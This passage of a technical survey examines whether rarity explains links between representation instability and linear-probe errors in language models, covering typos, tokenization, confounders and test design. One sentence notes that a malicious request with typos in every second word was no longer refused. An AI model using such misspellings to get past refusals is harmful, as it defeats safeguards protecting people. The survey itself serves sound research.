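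Matthews and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that changing one letter removes 40% to 60% of a word's "semantic identity", since a rank correlation of 0.5 does not mean that half the meaning is lost. But the difference between words with few and many tokens appeared in all five families, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one tokenizer.

Li and colleagues looked more closely at which tokens a misspelling preserves. They misspelled adjectives and measured the cosine similarity between the original and misspelled versions. The last row gives the similarity between the original words and the unrelated word "the":

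| Effect of the misspelling | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the word's only token | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Replaces all of several tokens | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Replaces some tokens and keeps others | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Keeps every token and adds more | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Comparison with "the" | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

In all three models, when a misspelling replaced a word's only token, the misspelled word's representation was less similar to the original word's than the representation of "the" was. Representations changed less when words kept more of their tokens. The misspellings that kept every token repeated letters, as in "hilariousss", so their representations may have changed less partly because such misspellings are easier to recognise than typos. Among misspellings that replaced a word's only token, similarity fell as the number of new tokens rose.

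Words whose representations moved further were not always misclassified more often. Li and colleagues also trained classifiers to judge whether a word was positive or negative, and tested them on misspellings of words they had originally classified correctly. The classifiers were sometimes more accurate on words that had lost their only token than on words that had lost several, even though the representations of the first group had moved further.

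### Token count is not frequency

Matthews and colleagues grouped words by number of tokens, not by frequency. The two are related because tokenizers learn their vocabularies mainly from frequency, but some common words are long enough to take several tokens, and a short rare word can be a single token. The result also depends on the tokenizer. Vocabularies in *TokSuite* range from 259 to more than 256,000 tokens, and a larger vocabulary can include more rare words as single tokens. With such a tokenizer, a typo could break up a rare word as badly as a common one.

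Word length may also explain part of the result. Words with many tokens tend to be long, so one wrong letter changes a smaller share of their letters and leaves more clues to the original word. A random change to a short word can produce another real word, such as "beat" from "bear", and the representation should then change because the meaning has changed.

Averaging a word's token vectors also makes words with many tokens look more stable. Suppose that all token vectors have the same length and are perpendicular. If a typo replaces a word's only token with an unrelated one, the cosine similarity between the two versions is 0. If it replaces two of eight tokens with unrelated ones and leaves the other six vectors unchanged, the similarity between the averages is 0.75, although the model has not corrected for the typo in either case. Attention would usually shift the vectors of the unchanged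 tokens a little, but in GPT-2 and BLOOM each token receives information only from earlier ones, so unchanged tokens before the typo keep exactly the same vectors.

This matters because many probes read a single token. If a probe reads the last token of a long word and the typo is in that token, the unchanged tokens earlier in the word may help much less than the averages suggest.

Random letters may also exaggerate the harm to common words. People often make the same typing errors, so a model will have seen the usual misspellings of common words many times in training. *TokSuite* notes that a tokenizer trained on web pages may have its own token for "teh". Such a typo doesn't split the word into pieces, and the model may have learned what it means. The model is much less likely to have seen a given typo in a rare word.

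Typos therefore probably disturb common words more than rare ones at the word itself, but this is an inference from token counts. A direct test would compare common and rare words with the same length and number of tokens, and no published study appears to have done that.

### Word dropout and character noise

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), Tao, Friedland and Kong compared how different models respond to missing words and wrong letters. They first tested nine models that turn a sentence into a single vector. The models scored the similarity of sentence pairs, and performance was the rank correlation between these scores and human ratings. They removed random words or replaced random letters at rates of up to 50%, then divided each model's performance on the noisy text by its performance on clean text.

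The models responded almost identically to removed words but differed more in their response to replaced characters. With 10% of words removed, they kept between 87% and 89% of their original performance. With 10% of characters replaced, they kept between 51% and 63%. Averaged over all noise levels, the standard deviation between models was 2.2% of the mean for removed words and 14.2% for replaced characters.

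Tao and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to tokenization, because removing a word, unlike misspelling it, usually doesn't make the tokenizer split any text differently. They counted the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original sequence into the noisy one. At a noise rate of 10%, this count was 6 to 10 times as high for character noise as for word dropout.

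That comparison exaggerates the effect of a single typo. Replacing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words, because each letter can change independently, while 10% word dropout removes only 10% of words. The difference is smaller for single edits. One wrong character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, and one missing word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

Three other results support the tokenization explanation:

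- The spread between models under character noise fell from 14.2% to 5.6% or 8.6% within groups that share a tokenizer. These groups are small, and their models may be alike in other ways.
- When the researchers concentrated the same amount of character noise into longer blocks, it changed fewer tokens, and the spread fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.
- They gave the same further training to three models with ordinary tokenizers and to CANINE, which reads individual characters. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its performance and the others kept 49% to 55%. All four coped about equally well with missing words.

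The CANINE result is the most convincing because a character-level model has no larger tokens to break. But CANINE lost 30% of its performance, so tokenization can't account for all of the damage. *TokSuite* offers weaker evidence that reading individual characters or bytes makes a model more robust to noise. Its 14 models differ only in their tokenizers, and the byte-level model was among the most robust across five languages. But on English questions with keyboard errors or typos, the byte-level model's accuracy fell slightly more than the average for all 14.

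The number of changed tokens also doesn't determine how far a representation moves. When Tao and colleagues compared word noise and character noise that changed the same number of tokens, word noise moved the representation about three times as far. A missing word has to be inferred from context alone, without the clues to the writer's meaning that a misspelled word still contains.

This is some reason to expect word dropout to have a larger effect when the missing word is rare. The model can often predict a missing "the" but may be unable to recover the name of a drug. Conti and colleagues cite earlier evidence that rare words carry more information. But Tao and colleagues did not sort their results by word frequency, so the nearly identical averages could hide large differences between words.

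### Do newer models repair the damage?

Tao and colleagues also measured how much noise changed the next-token probabilities of 18 text-generating models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models again differed less under word dropout (2.0%) than under character noise (4.8%). Larger models were not necessarily more stable. Among the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models, the change caused by 10% character noise rose from 0.306 at 3 billion parameters to 0.362 at 72 billion, out of a maximum of 0.693.

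Large models can nevertheless understand text split into very small pieces. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports tests of models on school maths problems that were spelled correctly but had every character as a separate token. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 91.4%, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 93.6% to 88.3%. Smaller models did less well.

These results need not conflict. A model can assign quite different probabilities to the next token and still reach the right answer after many more tokens. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* also found that the neurons that help models recover misspelled words responded more strongly to 16 typos than to one. A broken token may therefore seriously reduce the accuracy of a probe that reads it immediately but have little effect on the model's final answer.

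*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) splits correctly spelled words into tokens in different ways, which separates the effect of tokenization from that of misspelling. For each word, it draws 50 random splits and measures the distance between the last token's hidden state under each split and under the usual one, after scaling both vectors to length 1. The words are the 1,000 most common in English, so the results can't show whether rare words behave differently, but the same procedure would work on rare words.

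### Expected effects by type of noise

The table shows which words are likely to be less stable under each disturbance. Only the first two rows are based on comparisons of words or tokens by frequency.

| Disturbance | Less stable words | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining static word vectors | Rare, on average, with wide variation | Measured in several studies, with some conflicting results |
| Replacing a token with its nearest neighbour | Rare | Measured at the embedding layer of one BERT model |
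| Random wrong letter, read at the word itself | Probably common | Inferred from token counts in five model families |
| Familiar typo such as "teh" | Unclear | Inferred: the model may have learned common misspellings |
| Unusual split of a correctly spelled word | Probably common | Inferred: the usual split is often a single token |
| Word dropout | Probably rare | Inferred: context is less likely to reveal a missing rare word |
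| Gaussian noise on embeddings | Unclear | Not measured by frequency in these studies |

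## Does rarity account for the link between instability and error?

Nobody knows whether rarity explains the link between instability and probe error, because no published study appears to have measured rarity, instability and probe error on the same inputs. Wendlandt and colleagues came close with their retrained word vectors, but they didn't report what share of the link was due to word frequency. Rarity seems to make facts harder to recover with a linear map. But probes that detect a model's wrong answers do badly on a kind of error that is most common for well-known subjects, so rare inputs are not always the hardest.

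### Three ways rarity could be involved

Suppose a researcher finds that a part-of-speech probe makes more mistakes on words with unstable representations. Rarity could cause both. A rare word's representation might be unstable because the model was trained on few examples of the word, and the probe might misclassify the word because the probe's own training set also had few examples. In that case, the instability would not be causing the mistakes.

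Rarity could also cause errors through instability. A rare word's poorly learned representation might move so easily that ordinary differences between sentences push it across the probe's decision boundary. Instability would then be a mediator, a step on the causal path from rarity to error.

The third possibility is that instability and error have separate causes. For example, a word's instability might depend on how the tokenizer splits it, while the errors come from a misplaced decision boundary in the probe.

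| Causal picture | Instability and error, among equally rare words | Rarity and error, among equally unstable words |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity causes both | Unrelated | Related |
| Rarity causes instability, which causes error | Related | Unrelated |
| Separate causes | Unrelated, as they were before the control | Related only if rarity causes the errors |

Real data could easily mix these pictures. Rarity might cause some errors through instability and others directly.

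### Partial correlation

The simplest way to hold rarity fixed is to compare words within narrow bands of frequency. Partial correlation does something similar for all the words at once. Write I for instability, E for error and R for rarity, and let r be the ordinary correlation between two of them. The correlation between instability and error with rarity held fixed is

r(I, E given R) = (r_IE − r_IR · r_ER) / √((1 − r_IR²)(1 − r_ER²))

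Suppose that instability correlates with error at 0.30 and with rarity at 0.60, and that error correlates with rarity at 0.45. The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.30 − 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.03, and the denominator is √(0.64 × 0.7975), or about 0.71. Controlling for rarity therefore reduces the correlation between instability and error from 0.30 to about 0.04.

You can also get the same number by fitting one straight line that predicts instability from rarity and another that predicts error from rarity, then correlating what the lines leave unexplained. The method's weakness is therefore that it removes only the linear effect of rarity. Word counts range from a handful to many millions, so researchers should normally use their logarithms or ranks.

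Controlling for rarity can also reveal a link between instability and error that the raw correlation hides. A one-letter typo probably disturbs common words more than rare ones, so instability in a typo test might correlate negatively with rarity, say at −0.30. If error still correlates with rarity at 0.45 but doesn't correlate with instability, the partial correlation between instability and error, controlling for rarity, is 0.16. Unstable words would then be somewhat more error-prone than equally rare stable ones.

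### Why controlling for rarity is not enough

With perfect measurements, the partial correlation would distinguish a common cause from a mediator. Real measurements are noisy, and the worked example shows how this can mislead. A partial correlation of 0.04 looks like strong evidence for a common cause. But the same three correlations could arise if rarity caused errors only through instability:

- Rarity correlates with a word's true instability at 0.95.
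- True instability correlates with error at 0.47.
- The researcher estimates instability from a few typos, and the estimate correlates with true instability at only 0.63.

Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives correlations of 0.95 × 0.63 = 0.60 between rarity and measured instability, 0.95 × 0.47 = 0.45 between rarity and error, and 0.63 × 0.47 = 0.30 between measured instability and error. Holding rarity fixed removes most of the variation in true instability, so what remains in measured instability is mostly noise. Holding measured instability fixed instead still leaves a correlation of 0.35 between rarity and error, even though rarity has no direct effect on error in this example.

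A noisy measure of rarity causes the opposite mistake. Suppose instability and error are correlated only because rarity causes both. If rarity correlates with instability at 0.6 and with error at 0.5, instability and error correlate at 0.30. A researcher who can't count words in the training text uses a substitute that correlates with true rarity at 0.7, about as well as perplexity matched actual counts in Haller and colleagues' comparison. After controlling for this substitute, the correlation between instability and error is still 0.18, so instability seems to matter when it has no effect.

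An experiment that changed instability without changing the words would be better evidence than either control. David and colleagues came close by adding a passage, which reduced the effect of typos and also improved detection on text without them. But reading the representation at a later token changes more than its stability, and detection may have improved because that token carries more information about the user's intent.

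### A control that removed nearly half of a correlation

Controls can substantially change the results of probing studies. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, trained a linear probe on the activations of the smallest GPT-2 model to predict where the model's next-token predictions would be poor. The probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the model's loss on each token. The correlation fell to 0.289 after Carmichael controlled for the length of the activation vector and the model's confidence (the highest probability it gave to any next token). (An earlier version of the paper gave 0.549 and 0.282.) Controlling for length alone left the correlation at 0.514, so the whole drop came from controlling for confidence.

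Across 14 models, the same two controls removed 60% of the raw correlation on average. Adding a third control, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, reduced it further:

| Controls | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 |
| Confidence and vector length | 0.289 | 0.240 |
| Confidence, vector length and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 |

In a further analysis, Carmichael used four controls, including how often each token occurred in the probe's training text. Together they accounted for about 67% of the raw signal, but they overlapped so much that confidence's share ranged from −2% to 26%, depending on the order in which the controls entered the calculation. A study of instability could have the same problem if it controlled for frequency, word length and number of tokens, which are also closely related. It might show how much the three explain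 together but not how much rarity contributes.

This experiment concerns the language model's loss, not a probe's mistakes. The drop shows that much of the probe's information was already available from the model's output. It does not show that the probe was using irrelevant information. The model computes its confidence from the same activations that the probe reads, so the two would overlap even if the probe had found a real internal sign of difficulty.

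### Rare facts are harder to recover linearly

The best evidence that rarity could cause probe errors comes from research on factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested whether a single linear map could stand in for the model's own computation across a whole relation:

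o ≈ W·s + b

Here s is the middle-layer representation of the subject, such as "Miles Davis", and o is the final representation from which the model predicts the object, "trumpet". They estimated W by averaging the Jacobian (how strongly o responds to small changes in s) over eight examples. They then edited s to make the model give a different answer from the same relation, such as "guitar". The share of successful edits, which they call causality, measures how well the linear map works.

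They also counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training text of three models. Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of this count, averaged over each relation. The correlations with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) and the object alone (0.59) were lower, so how often two terms occur together seems to matter more than how common each one is. Above a certain count, causality averaged more than 0.9:

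| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

The two larger models needed fewer examples, although three models are too few to establish a trend. In the OLMo models, relations above the threshold had high causality even early in training. This suggests that the number of examples mattered more than how much other text the models had seen.

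A model can correctly recall rare facts that the linear map fails to recover. Given five worked examples, OLMo-7B named the constellation a star belongs to with 84% accuracy, but causality was only 44%. The stars and their constellations occurred together about 21 times on average. A linear probe might similarly fail on rare facts that the model recalls correctly.

However, these are averages over relations, which differ in more than frequency, and Merullo and colleagues did not vary frequency experimentally. They also added no noise, so their results support a link between rarity and linear readability but don't show whether instability is part of it. Haller and colleagues compared exam topics and found no sign that wider coverage made a topic more robust.

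### Estimating rarity from the representation

Merullo and colleagues then reversed the analysis and tried to predict frequency from how well the linear map worked, which could be useful for models whose training text is secret. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and tested it on relations it had not seen. For OLMo-7B, about 70% of the forest's estimates of how often an object occurred were within a factor of ten of the true count. This was roughly 30 percentage points better than using only the language model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the correct answer.

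The method worked less well across models. These are the shares of estimates within a factor of ten:

| Count to predict | Training and test models | With measures of the linear map | With probability and accuracy only | Guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | OLMo to GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object | GPT-J to OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject and object together | OLMo to GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
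| Subject and object together | GPT-J to OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The co-occurrence estimates are the most disappointing, because co-occurrence was the count most closely related to the quality of the linear map. Individual estimates could also be very wrong. "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text. The method estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. Using such a rough measure of rarity as a control would leave much of rarity's effect in place.

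### Probes can fail on well-known subjects

For some probes, common inputs may be harder than rare ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, and divided the wrong answers into two kinds. An associated hallucination relies on something the model has learned about the subject. For example, a model might answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city often mentioned with him. An unassociated hallucination is closer to a guess about someone the model has learned little about.

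To tell them apart, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If they changed more than they did on average for correct answers, the error counted as associated. The researchers then trained separate detectors for each kind of error. These are the AUROCs for distinguishing wrong answers from correct ones:

| Detector | Llama-3-8B, unassociated | Llama-3-8B, associated | Mistral-7B, unassociated | Mistral-7B, associated |
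|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Popularity here means the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. It predicted unassociated errors nearly as well as the probe did, so the probe may mostly have been detecting whether the model had learned about the subject. Popularity was useless for predicting associated errors, and the probe predicted them poorly.

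Associated errors made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of its answers about the least popular. Overall, 48% of its answers about the most popular subjects were wrong, compared with 95% for the least popular, so a probe that always predicted "wrong" would be more accurate on the least popular subjects. A correctness probe could therefore make fewer mistakes on rare subjects simply because the model's answers about them are usually wrong.

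Methods that check whether several answers agree also struggled to tell associated errors from correct answers. Some errors that probes miss may therefore concern common subjects and be fairly stable, the opposite of what the claim predicts. But Cheang and colleagues did not measure how the representations responded to noise.

Two other studies found little connection between rarity and the models' own errors. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports that popularity did not explain why some wrong answers stay highly consistent (AUROC 0.41 on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame). *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models on matching phrases to standard medical codes. A concept's frequency in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries had a correlation of only −0.04 with how often models invented a code for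 it. That correlation may understate the effect of rarity, because it captures only a linear relationship and because hospital notes may not reflect the models' training data.

### Familiar fiction and invented names

The test by Dies and colleagues, which they call P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), is the closest attempt to connect familiarity with the stability of truth probes. It covers 21 models with about 3 to 72 billion parameters and three subjects: the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Besides true and false statements, the researchers used two kinds that are neither:

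- Fictional statements come from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean."
- Synthetic statements use invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." A program generated the names to imitate the letter patterns of either the real statements or the fictional ones.

The researchers first trained a linear probe to separate true statements from all others. They then retrained it with the fictional or synthetic statements labelled as true. A retraction is a genuinely true statement that the first probe accepted and the retrained probe rejected. The retraction rate is the share of accepted statements that were retracted.

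Relabelling changes the probe's boundary but adds no noise to the input, so the representations of the test statements stay the same. The result also concerns how familiar the relabelled statements are, whereas the claim about rarity concerns the statement the probe is classifying. Even a large effect is therefore weak evidence about typos or other input noise.

For the probes, the effect was small. The following rates pool the 21 models:

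| Statements relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, imitating real names | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Synthetic, imitating fictional names | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Fictional | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Random vectors | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Synthetic statements caused more retractions than fictional ones for medicines, fewer for cities and about as many for definitions. The last row is a control in which the researchers relabelled meaningless random vectors with similar statistics to the real activations. For medicines and definitions, these vectors caused about as many retractions as the synthetic statements did, which makes it hard to attribute the probes' retractions to unfamiliar content.

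The effect was much larger when Dies and colleagues tested the models' own answers. They put 100 fictional or synthetic statements in the prompt before asking whether a real statement was correct. For cities, the median retraction rate was 51% or 53% after synthetic statements, depending on which names the statements imitated, and 27% after fictional ones. For definitions, it was 49% or 67% after synthetic statements and 34% after fictional ones. These rates measure the model's errors rather than a probe's.

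### Limits of the familiarity measure

Dies and colleagues couldn't count how often the models had seen each statement, so they assumed that well-known fiction was in the training data and that the invented names in the synthetic statements were not. They checked this by measuring the probability each model gave to the last part of a statement, such as the place where a city is said to be. On average, these endings were more probable in fictional statements than in synthetic ones, as expected.

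That difference varied between subjects, however. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the fictional endings were about eight times as probable as the synthetic ones for cities, but less than twice as probable for medicines. If familiarity drove the probes' retractions, the predicted pattern should have been clearer for cities than for medicines, but the pattern appeared for medicines and reversed for cities. The check is also imperfect, because some fictional cities are in real places such as Rhode Island, and a model would assign those endings a high probability even if it had never been trained on the story.

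The groups of relabelled statements differed in size as well as familiarity when the researchers retrained the probes, which is another complication. The city data contained 700 fictional statements, 960 synthetic ones that imitated fictional names and 1,752 synthetic ones that imitated real names.

The study gives some evidence that a probe's judgments of rare facts are easier to overturn. The researchers grouped the retracted statements by the similarity of their activations and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to describe each group. Rare or obscure concepts, such as "ptomaine" and "nard", were a theme in 15 of the 21 models. But ambiguous names and technical terms were also common themes, and the researchers had told Claude to look for rarity and familiarity, among other patterns. Comparing word counts between retracted and unretracted statements would be more convincing.

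### The same activations can look stable or unstable

Dies and colleagues repeated the probe experiment on the same models and statements with a second type of linear probe, the mean-difference probe, whose direction is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the others. This probe looked far less stable. When the researchers relabelled random vectors as true, its pooled retraction rates were 40% for cities, 54% for medicines and 79% for definitions, compared with 2%, 3% and 5% for the main probe.

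The mean-difference probe is probably unstable because it depends directly on the class averages. In the city data, the random vectors made up about a quarter of everything labelled true, enough to shift the average for that class a long way. The main probe learns its boundary from examples and can give such vectors less influence. The researchers therefore attribute the instability to the mean-difference probe and not to the models' representations.

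The choice of probe also changed the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar statements. With the mean-difference probe, synthetic statements caused more retractions than fictional ones for all three subjects, including cities, where the main probe showed the reverse. A researcher using only one of these probes could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion about whether unfamiliarity makes truth judgments less stable.

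## What makes a perturbation test misleading, and how should one be run?

A badly designed perturbation test can show a false link between instability and probe error, or hide a real one. Most of these faults are easy to fix. The hardest part is showing that instability predicts errors better than the probe's margin and the word's frequency already do, on words outside the probe's training set.

### Edits that change the label or the tokens

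Even a one-letter edit can change the correct label. If it turns "read" into "road", a part-of-speech probe that switches from verb to noun is right. Typos are less likely to change the label of a longer message, but they still can. David and colleagues used a language model to compare original and mistyped prompts, and it rated the user's intent as the same in 94.6% of pairs. Some of the remaining pairs may be rating errors, but even a few per cent of changed labels matters when a probe's error rate is only a few per cent.

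Whether a perturbation changes the correct label also depends on what the probe predicts. In one example, a request with typos in every second word was still malicious, but the model no longer refused it. The correct label stays the same for a probe that detects malicious intent, but changes for one that predicts whether the model will refuse. If a probe predicts whether the model's answer is correct, every perturbed copy needs a new label. For other probes, researchers can discard edits that produce another dictionary word and have people label a sample of the copies without seeing the probe's predictions.

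Tokenizers split the same typo differently, so one edit can also affect the input of each model differently. A test can separate the effects of spelling and splitting by using three kinds of edit: typos that keep the number of tokens, typos that change it, and unusual splits of correctly spelled words. Using only typos that keep the number of tokens would probably exclude many common words, because few misspellings of a one-token word are also single tokens.

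### Noise that no text would produce

Gaussian noise can move a representation to a point that no text would produce. Reblitz-Richardson points out in the fragility study that rescaling the noise for each layer does not fully solve this, because layers also differ in how their variation is spread over directions. Suppose that representations in one layer typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by 0.1 in another. Noise of 1 unit is a tenth of the typical variation in the first direction but ten times the typical variation in the second. A probe that relies on the second direction will look fragile, even if real typos hardly move representations along it.

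A better approach is to measure how typos shift the vectors of other inputs and generate noise with the same covariance as those shifts. Even then, the noisy vectors may differ from real ones in ways that covariance does not capture. The conclusion should therefore rest on tests that edit the text, with Gaussian noise as a supplement.

### Noise sizes and grids that stop too early

Researchers should report noise as a fraction of the typical size of the vector it disturbs, because noise that is small for one part of a model can be large for another. *Output Dilution* (2026), also by Reblitz-Richardson, compares an ordinary model with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that passes each token through 8 of 64 small networks in every layer. The combined output of these networks was on a scale 74 times smaller than that of the ordinary model's MLP, so noise that is small compared with OLMoE's whole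 representation can be large compared with what the small networks add to it.

Researchers should also choose the noise sizes before seeing the results. Otherwise, they can pick whichever size makes instability look most useful. Fixing a rule in advance prevents this but does not correct a flawed measure. In the fragility study, Reblitz-Richardson decided that a late-training fall in critical noise would count as real if it was at least 1.0 and larger than the variation between random splits of the data. The fall was 2.19 and met both criteria, but it largely disappeared after he corrected for the scale of the activations.

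A range of noise levels that stops too early can hide differences completely. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained linear probes to detect six kinds of moral concern, such as care and fairness, and dilemmas in which two of them conflict. The test of critical noise used five levels: 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. If accuracy never fell below 60%, the recorded value was also 10. A value of 10 could therefore stand for a true critical noise of 4 or of 400. These are averages over the layers of OLMo-2 1B:

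| Probe | Critical noise | Critical noise, corrected for scale |
|---|---|---|
| One moral concern | 5.02 | 10.0 |
| All dilemmas together | 3.81 | 10.0 |
| One type of dilemma | 3.55 | 9.31 |

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the differences in the first column came from activation scale. That may be right, but this test can't show it. An average of 10.0 means that practically every layer had the highest value the test could record, so the first two probes would look identical even if one tolerated ten times as much noise as the other.

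The same limit affects two other comparisons in the study. Before the scale correction, critical noise was about 2.3 times as high in the ordinary model as in OLMoE. After it, the values were 10.0 for the ordinary model and 8.2 for OLMoE, but 10.0 is again the highest level tested, so the true ratio is unknown. The study also reports that critical noise averaged 10.6 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 5.0 in the 1-billion-parameter one. The larger model was tested at noise levels up to 100, and only 1 of its 192 values was at that maximum. The smaller model's figures seem to come from tests that stopped at 10, so the different limits may explain part of the gap.

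Coarse steps between noise levels can reverse a result. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the scale correction to the fine-tuning experiment using the five noise levels, the order of the models flipped. An exact calculation from the probes' margins showed no reversal. Researchers can always use the exact calculation for a linear probe and Gaussian noise. For other noise, they should extend the levels until every probe fails and report how many values are at the maximum.

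### Cosine similarity and a few large coordinates

One large coordinate can keep cosine similarity close to 1 even when the other coordinates change a lot. Let h = (100, 1, 2) and h′ = (100, 2, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.9995, an angle of less than 2°, but without the first coordinate the two vectors are perpendicular.

In language models, a few coordinates often dominate the cosine similarity between representations. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found one to five such coordinates in the later layers of BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averaged 180 while the others averaged about zero. After the researchers removed the most dominant coordinate, the new similarities between tokens explained only 2.8% of the variation in the old ones. These dominant coordinates did not have a correspondingly large influence on the models'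 predictions. They were strongly related to a token's position and to punctuation, so an edit that adds a token or changes a full stop might shift them without changing the meaning much.

More recent models differ in this respect. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, computed a direction for negation in each of four languages by subtracting the average representation of positive sentences from that of negative ones. They then measured how similar the four directions were, with and without the largest coordinate:

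| Model | Average cosine | Without the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.540 | 0.642 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.667 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.658 | 0.657 |

The coordinate made the languages look almost identical in the two larger Gemma models, but less alike than they otherwise were in the smallest. Yet removing it from the Gemma directions changed their success rate at adding or removing a "not" in the models' translations by an average of less than one percentage point.

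A shared direction causes a similar problem even when it isn't a single coordinate. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in the final layers of models such as Llama-3-8B. In models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50–90% of the variation in those layers. Distances there will mostly reflect movement along these directions, which may have little effect on the probe's predictions.

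The result of a perturbation test can depend heavily on the choice of measure. In the typo experiment by Matthews and colleagues, one-token words looked unstable by rank correlation, but in several of the models the average cosine similarity between a word and its misspelling was close to 1.

The usual remedy is to standardize each coordinate before measuring distance, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation on a separate set of texts. Reporting a rank correlation is also a useful check. David and colleagues also recommend angles over cosines, because a 30° rotation moves a vector about three times as far as a 10° rotation, but their cosines, 0.866 and 0.985, look similar.

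Cosine similarity also varies with word frequency, and standardizing may not remove this problem. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, compared BERT's representations of the same word in two sentences. Even when the word had the same meaning in both, the similarity tended to be lower for common words. For the most common tenth of words, people judged that 54% of pairs had the same meaning, while a cutoff on cosine similarity classified only 25% that way. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for how many senses each word had.

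A cosine-based measure of instability could have the same bias and make common words look less stable than they are, though their experiment involved no noise. Dividing a word's movement by the usual distance between its own occurrences would not fix this, because Zhou and colleagues found that occurrences of common words are also more spread out. Comparing words of similar frequency is safer.

### Results that belong to the probe

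A link between instability and error may hold for one probe but not for another trained on the same representations. Dies and colleagues showed in their relabelling experiment that two kinds of linear probe can differ greatly in how stable they appear.

Two probes of the same kind can also differ when they are trained on few examples. In the moral-knowledge study, each probe for a single moral concern had 2,049 parameters and 64 training sentences. Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes 200 times on resampled sentences. In the early layers, the average cosine similarity between the new and original weights was mostly between 0.74 and 0.80. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of about 37°, which is enough to change both the movement along w and the list of errors. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with probes trained on different samples.

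Researchers should also check whether the probe's threshold is in the right place. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the probes to longer texts about dilemmas, the ones for authority and loyalty did little better than chance. But every probe still scored the moral text above its neutral partner in more than 95% of pairs, so the problem was the threshold rather than the direction. A misplaced threshold produces errors that are stable under perturbation, and it also makes the margin a worse guide to the probe's errors. Reporting the AUROC of the probe's own score, along with the number of errors on each side of the threshold, would reveal the problem.

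### Statistical faults

A probe that misclassifies "run" in one sentence is likely to misclassify it in others, so occurrences of the same word are not independent observations. If each word occurs m times and errors on the same word have correlation ρ, the effective number of observations is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 200 words, 50 occurrences each and ρ = 0.3, the 10,000 occurrences carry about as much information as 637 independent ones. Confidence intervals that ignore this correlation are about four times too narrow.

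Intervals can also leave out the most important source of uncertainty. The moral-knowledge study's intervals for critical noise come from ten random draws of noise on the same sentences. They show how much the result varies between draws, but not how much it would change with other sentences.

Easy tasks produce too few errors to measure precisely how well instability predicts them. A probe that is 99% accurate on 2,000 inputs makes only 20 mistakes, so the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.70 would run from about 0.57 to 0.83. With 400 mistakes among 4,000 inputs, it would run from about 0.67 to 0.73. A perfect score on a small test set is also weak evidence of high accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson notes that 16 correct answers out of 16 are compatible with a true accuracy of only 79%.

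Choosing the best layer or noise level on the test set makes the result look too good. Suppose instability doesn't predict mistakes at all, and a researcher tries 20 independent settings on the 2,000 inputs with 20 mistakes. The best of the 20 AUROCs will be about 0.62 on average. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the inflation is usually smaller in practice. Choosing the settings on a separate set of inputs avoids it. Dies and colleagues took their layers from earlier work and checked the two layers on either side.

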